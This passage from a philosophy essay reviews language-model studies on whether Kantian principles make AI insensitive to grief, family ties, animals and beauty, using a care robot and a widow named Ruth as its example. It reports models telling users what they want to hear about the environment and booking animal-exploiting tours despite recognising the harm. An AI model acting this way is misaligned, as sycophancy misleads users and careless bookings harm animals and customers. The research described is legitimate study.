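Misselhorn argues that generative AI can make some aesthetic decisions but can't produce art in the proper sense, because it can't bear aesthetic responsibility for what it makes. An image generator can darken a sky, for example. If a painter does so, we can ask her why, and she may defend the choice or admit that it spoiled the picture.

A language model can also defend its choices and change them when someone criticises it, so aesthetic responsibility must involve more than answering questions. The painter means something by her picture and has to live with having painted it. Misselhorn holds that moral responsibility requires consciousness, free will and intentionality. If aesthetic responsibility requires them too, a fluent explanation isn't enough.

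The same might be said of a gesture such as a condolence, which is fitting partly because somebody took the trouble to write it. A neighbour who threw away three drafts and a program that took a second could produce cards with identical words. Many widows would still mind learning that theirs came from the program, just as the guests in Kant's story would mind learning about the boy in the thicket.

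A robot may still be able to strike the right tone, because it can be open about what it is, whereas the host's trick relied on deception. Ruth might not want condolences from a robot, but she could still appreciate that it lowered its voice.

### Telling Ruth about Thursday

In version B, Ruth knows what her son wants and has reluctantly agreed. The robot could tell her at breakfast, "Tree removal is confirmed for Thursday at eight. Please keep the back door locked." The message is true and useful and treats nobody merely as a means, so a bare Kantian agent would have no reason to put it differently.

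A thoughtful neighbour might have noticed that Thursday was Ruth's wedding anniversary and that the tree was about to flower. She would have asked whether Ruth wanted to wait until the blossom was over, and whether she wanted to be at home when the men came. Duties of courtesy and beneficence give a full Kantian robot reason to ask too, but only if it knows about the anniversary and sees why it matters. Its builders could add a rule against felling trees on anniversaries, but the rule would not suit a widow who chose that day so that she could say goodbye to the tree properly.

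Ruth enjoys the blossom, which gives the robot a reason to suggest waiting. If she were glad to be rid of the tree and nobody else could see it, its beauty would give a full Kantian robot no reason to spare it. A person about to cut down the tree in full flower might still hesitate. Kant would think well of the person for hesitating, but he wouldn't say the robot had done wrong by going ahead.

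## What experiments with language models show

A robot that could discuss the pear tree with Ruth would probably run on a language model. Researchers can test what such a model does when given Kantian principles, but so far they have mostly tested whether it sounds Kantian or refuses harmful requests. Other researchers have studied how models respond to suffering, family ties and animals, but without giving them Kantian principles.

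### A model trained on a Kantian constitution

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained what is probably the closest thing yet to a Kantian language model. They started with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and made it follow any instruction, harmful or not. They also wrote four constitutions, each with ten principles for an AI:

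- The deontological constitution, based on Kant, puts duties and prohibitions before good results.
- The consequentialist constitution judges everything by its results.
- The virtuous constitution asks for good judgement and an excellent character.
- The subordinate constitution, adapted from Aristotle's account of natural slavery, tells the AI to serve human goals and set none of its own.

The small model learned its constitution indirectly. A much larger model, Hermes 3, criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests until they fitted the constitution. The small model then trained on the 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

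One of the requests was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. Hermes refused under all four constitutions, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer warns that the plan would cause the colleague pain and destroy trust in the team. The deontological answer appeals to the colleague's dignity and rights, and adds that "we must keep our own moral agency untainted", but doesn't mention how the colleague would feel. Critics of Kant would have predicted this omission, although it is only one example.

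To test how far the training would spread, Del Pinal and colleagues also made narrow versions of each model, whose 500 safety examples were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. They then gave every model 240 harmful requests of many kinds. The table shows the percentage of answers that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified as harmful. Before any of this training, it was 92.1%.

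| Constitution | Trained on many kinds of harm | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

After broad training, the virtuous model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe, with no significant difference between the deontological and consequentialist models. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. The Kantian constitution therefore worked about as well as the main alternatives at teaching a model to refuse.

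A second test asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics, such as that it has duties it must uphold whatever the consequences. These are the percentages of agreement for the deontological models:

| Model | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before constitutional training | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Trained on many kinds of harm | 63 | 16 | 80 | 53 |
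| Trained on harassment only | 96 | 35 | 89 | 53 |
| Trained on illegal acts only | 94 | 60 | 96 | 55 |

Training on five hundred answers about harassment was enough to make the model's answers to unrelated questions recognisably deontological. Oddly, broad training didn't raise its agreement with deontological statements, though it sharply lowered its agreement with utilitarian ones. The broadly trained consequentialist model, by contrast, agreed with 82% of the utilitarian statements and 13% of the deontological ones.

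Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test whether the deontological model had become worse at noticing distress. A model can refuse to help with harassment without being able to tell that a widow is upset, and it can agree that duty comes first while still being kind to her. Neither test requires the model to care for anyone, and neither covers animals or beauty.

The constitution also differs from Kant's ethics. It includes special obligations to children and dependents, which a bare Kantian agent lacks, but omits Kant's duty to make other people's happiness one's end. One article treats causing harm as worse than allowing it. The humanity program similarly permitted Bob to leave Alice to drown. If a model trained on this constitution neglected Ruth, the cause might be the constitution's omission of a Kantian duty.

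### Sounding Kantian

Larger models can produce Kantian reasoning on request. *MoReBench* (2025) told models to reason within one of five moral frameworks and marked the results against a list of criteria for each. They averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but only 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. Models seem to imitate a theory more easily when people usually present it as a set of principles.

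A model may also name a theory without using it. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the case of a fire chief who thought he was allowed to take wood from trees his firefighters had felled. The model had to say whether punishing him was acceptable to someone who valued both ethical public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes. It selected ten moral considerations as relevant, including deontology, but its reasoning mentioned only two, both about upholding standards. The right answer was that the case was ambiguous, but the model gave too little weight to forgiveness and approved the punishment.

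Looking inside a model doesn't settle what makes it Kantian either. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compared a model's internal activity under a neutral instruction with its activity under an instruction to follow Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism. The difference gives a "steering vector", which researchers can add to the model's activity to push it towards a theory. The vectors for the two theories were interchangeable. The Kantian instruction may therefore add something that the utilitarian one also adds, perhaps a readiness to discuss moral theory.

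Kant's reputation for coldness also makes these experiments harder to interpret. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether models apply an ethical position consistently, assumes that a deontologist would reason coldly, "detached from emotional considerations". Many people describe Kant this way, so a language model's training data probably includes many such descriptions. If a model becomes cold when told to be a Kantian, it may be imitating the stereotype rather than following Kant, who told people to visit sickrooms and cultivate their compassion.

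*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) gives further reason not to trust a model just because it uses the right words. Fukui ran more than 600 simulations in which ten copies of a model talked in a group while a facilitator subjected them to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. Some groups got no ethical instructions, while others got short rules, rules with reasons, or a description of a virtuous character. He then counted words and phrases that suggested deliberation, such as weighing alternatives or taking someone else's point of view.

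GPT-4o mini repeated the wording of its instructions more faithfully than the other three models in most conditions, but showed the least deliberation. Its average deliberation score in the Japanese simulations was 7.9, compared with 45.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.3 was the most consistent across dilemmas in Japanese, but largely because it repeated the same response. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, compares this to patients who recite what a treatment programme taught them without changing.

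The comparison is suggestive, but counting phrases is a crude way to measure thought, and Fukui calls his measures exploratory. His count of references to other group members as individuals also favours models that write more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the highest total in English, but Qwen3-Next had slightly more references per thousand characters. Still, defenders of Kantian machines often praise their consistency, and Llama's results show that a machine can be consistent without paying much attention to anyone.

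### Adding screams, or a relative

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models respond to features that critics expect a Kantian machine to miss. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule, such as killing the leader of a criminal gang when that is the only way to save its hostages. They then reworded the dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spells out the good results of breaking the rule, another describes the suffering vividly, for example with "terrified screams", and a third replaces strangers with people close to the agent, such as "your family".

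Nineteen of the 22 models tended to keep the rule in the original dilemmas. The rewordings usually made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. Spelling out the results had the largest average effect on the models, followed by vivid suffering and then closeness. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, the order was different:

| Rewording | Increase in people's choice to break the rule |
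|---|---|
| Someone close is involved | 12.2 points |
| The suffering is vivid | 10.5 points |
| The good results are explicit | 8.3 points |

Most of the models seem to give more weight to results and less to relationships than people do, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded most to the emotional and relational versions. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept to the rules more firmly than older ones and changed their answers less.

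The models that followed the rules most strictly in the original dilemmas changed their answers about as much as the others when the wording changed. This is evidence against the idea that a machine that follows rules must be insensitive to feeling. But nobody had told these models to follow Kant, and all of them had learned from human writing, which often describes suffering and family.

It is also unclear how much a good agent's judgment should change when vivid screams are added to the story, since the number of hostages stays the same. A Kantian who refuses to kill the gang's leader in both versions may have noticed the screams and decided that they don't justify killing. To test for blindness to suffering, researchers need cases where responding to someone's distress breaks no rule, such as one where the agent could ask Ruth whether she would like to wait until the blossom is over.

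### Reporting a brother

A language model's answers may reflect that relationships matter to people and still give relationships little weight. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime, which ranges from shoving a person in a hallway to breaking into a house and clearing out the valuables. The culprit may be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The study asked the models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves.

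The models nearly always rated reporting as right, and on average, more than 90% of the time, they answered that they would do it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was close to them. For example, o3-mini rated reporting a best friend for burglary as right, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing so. That explanation was sensible, but loyalty had no effect on the model's judgment of what was right.

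The models seem to have recognized the relationship but given it no weight, since they represented it well enough to use it in their predictions. This happened without any Kantian instruction. Further tests on the open OLMo models suggest that the later stages of training, which teach a model what kind of answer people want, may contribute to this.

But the models' answers may be right. Someone who sees a brother beat a man until his bones break should probably report him, and a person who admits that most people wouldn't isn't blind to family ties. The question "Do you report it?" is also strange to ask a language model, because it has no brother. The study didn't observe what people do, so the models may have underestimated how willing people are to report a brother.

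A better test of attention to relationships would look at what happens after the decision. A sister who must report her brother might still urge him to turn himself in first, or find him a lawyer, and a yes-or-no question can't show whether a model would think of that.

### Equal shares and urgent needs

In medicine, the same problem appears as a conflict between fairness to everyone and care for the patient in front of you. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 invented cases about real rare diseases. Each case ended with two defensible options that favoured different values from a list of four: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. The models had to answer with a single letter.

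When justice was one of the two values, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than any other value. Most of these choices fell under what Zhao and colleagues call equality, and fewer gave priority to greater need or tried to correct a disadvantage. The researchers worry that models pay too little attention to how ill a patient is.

The evidence for that worry, which sounds like the charge against Kantian machines, is weaker than the headline result suggests. The definition of equality includes the question of whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A utilitarian who wants to help as many patients as possible might refuse the therapy for the same reason. How often the models chose each kind of justice also depends on how often the cases offered it.

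Whether an individual or a committee was deciding had a large effect. With the GPT models, the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the decision was an individual's. But almost all the cases involving justice had a committee, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't tell how far the models' preference for justice depended on the committee.

A care robot could face a similar choice if two residents rang for it at once. Giving each ten minutes would treat them equally, but it would be a bad policy if one had lost her glasses and the other had fallen downstairs. A full Kantian agent's duty to help people in need favours the one who fell.

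### Booking a bullfight

Some tests of how models treat animals go further and look at what the models do. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools to search for and book tourist activities. A customer might ask for an authentic spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals, and the options there include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof. On average across the 13 destinations, 65% of the options don't exploit animals, so a model booking at random would avoid exploitation 65% of the time.

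None of the ten models did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided exploitation in 64.7% of the tests, and GPT-5.5 in 19%. The researchers designed the tests so that the harmful option best matched the customer's request, so these results don't show that the models prefer cruelty. A human travel agent might have booked the bullfight too, and the study has no human results for comparison.

The researchers then changed only the description of the company the model was working for. The new company favoured trips that were good for "the people, animals, and places" they touched. The models now avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often, and Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 94% of the time. They had been able to recognise the harm before the change but hadn't acted on it. This suggests that the exact wording of a Kantian machine's constitution could matter a great deal. A constitution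 that included Kant's duties regarding animals might lead to very different bookings from one that listed only human beings.

The models were also inconsistent across activities. On average, the ten models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They tended to avoid an activity more when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. This evidence is limited because it covers only 13 destinations, but it fits Herman's point that an upbringing can teach someone what to overlook.

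Language models' answers about animals vary with the question. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that most models scored slightly lower than the average person on a standard questionnaire measuring prejudice against animals. But in dilemmas about whom to save, they chose one human over many animals much more often than people did. They also discussed killing pigs, cows and chickens quite readily, but almost always refused to discuss killing cats, dogs and dolphins. Kant's theory can't explain that difference, because he held that we have no duties to any nonhuman animal.

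Training that has nothing to do with ethics can also reduce a model's concern for animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested a model whose earlier training had encouraged compassion for animals, and which scored 60.2% on 30 questions about their welfare. Its score fell to 35.7% after further training to be generally helpful, but stayed roughly the same, at 65.2%, when the further training was in writing computer code instead. If a model scored lower on such questions after Kantian training, researchers would therefore have to check that the extra training itself wasn't responsible.

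### Environmental attitudes

In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues asked 31 models questions from a German government survey on the environment. Some questions measure feelings about the environment, such as worry about the conditions we are leaving to future generations, and others measure views about nature and natural resources. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both, and only four scored below it on both. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference.

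These models can evidently give the answers that a person who cares about the environment would give. But their answers changed when the researchers gave a model a role, such as a company's finance chief or an environmental campaigner. They also changed when the *user* claimed to hold such a role, which suggests that the models were partly fitting their answers to what users wanted to hear. A model might therefore agree with Ruth about the value of old trees and later agree with her son, even though the two disagree.

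High scores also don't show that a model values nature for its own sake, since a Kantian can worry about future generations because they will be human beings. To separate these two concerns, a survey would need questions about something like a rare beetle that nobody would miss. As with animals, the survey measures only a model's answers. The study didn't give the models practical tasks, such as planning a garden or ordering a tree felled.

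### Testing the objection directly

Together, these studies cover most of the things Kantian machines are said to be blind to, but none shows how Kantian principles affect a model's response to them. Many of the models are also old or small. The table gives each model's approximate age, but it gives sizes only for open models because the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini generally don't publish them.

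| Study | Models | Kantian principles? | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Pinal and colleagues | Mistral-7B (2023) | Yes | Refusals and ethical opinions |
| Fukui | GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B (2024); Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B (2025) | No | Deliberation under social pressure |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22 models of 4 billion to over 600 billion parameters, some from 2023 and others from 2025 | No | Results, vivid suffering and closeness |
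| *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and five models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B | No | Closeness to a wrongdoer |
| Zhao and colleagues | 11 models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5 (2025), with open models of 14 billion parameters and more | No | Fairness against a patient's interests |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Ten models, from GPT-4.1 (2025) to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (2026) | No | Harm to animals |
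| Kunkel and colleagues | 31 models, 14 of them open, including GPT-4.1 (2025) | No | Environmental attitudes |

A direct test would train copies of one recent base model on different constitutions. Three constitutions would be Kantian, one each for the bare agent, the full agent and an agent revised along Korsgaard's lines. Other copies would get a utilitarian constitution or one based on care ethics. A control copy would train on the same number of ordinary examples without a constitution, to separate the effect of the principles from that of extra training. None of the constitutions should name Kant, so that the model can't simply imitate how he is usually portrayed.

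Each copy would then act as Ruth's robot in pairs of cases that differ in a single fact:

- **Grief:** either her late husband or a previous owner planted the tree.
- **Relationship:** she has either refused her son's requests before without trouble, or never dared to.
- **Animals:** the nest in the tree holds either chicks or last year's leaves.
- **Beauty:** the tree is either about to flower or past flowering for good.

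Every case would follow version B, where Ruth has agreed, so that a rule against deception can't decide the case. The robot would have a calendar, a telephone and the power to book a tree surgeon, because models' opinions may not predict their actions. Some pairs of cases should differ only in the colour of the fence, to check that the robot isn't simply reacting to any difference between them.

Suppose the researchers count how often the robot talks to Ruth before booking. The loss of sensitivity that comes with Kantian training is then:

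Loss = (control with grief − control without grief) − (Kantian with grief − Kantian without grief)

If the control copy talks to her first in 70% of the cases with grief and 20% of those without, grief raises its rate by 50 percentage points. If the Kantian copy does so in 45% and 15%, grief raises its rate by only 30 points, a loss of 20 points. With 400 independent cases of each of the four kinds, the standard error of the loss is at most 5 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a loss of 20 points.

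The formula can mislead, though. A Kantian robot that respected Ruth enough to talk to her first in every case would score 100% with or without grief. The formula would give it a loss of 50 points, although it protects her better than the control does. Researchers would therefore have to report the separate percentages and look at what each robot did with Ruth's answers.

Researchers could also test for each kind of blindness separately. If the robot's summary of the case leaves out Ruth's husband, the input is missing. If the summary includes him but the robot books the tree surgeon just as readily, it is giving that information no weight. Researchers could check for missing responses by having bereaved people rate the robot's messages to Ruth without knowing which copy wrote them.

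Even a good result would not show where the sensitivity came from. Unlike a theorem prover, a language model is trained on many letters, novels and memoirs about loss before it is trained on Kantian principles. A copy whose Kantian training covered only the formal tests might still be considerate to Ruth because of those earlier texts. To find out, researchers could have the same language model write the maxims and a theorem prover give the verdicts. If the considerate behaviour disappeared, it hadn't come from the formal test.

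The experiment would need more than one base model. Fukui confirmed an earlier finding about how Llama responds to ethical instructions in Japanese, but the full pattern didn't appear in any of the other three models or in Llama when it worked in English. A Kantian constitution might likewise make one model colder and another more attentive.
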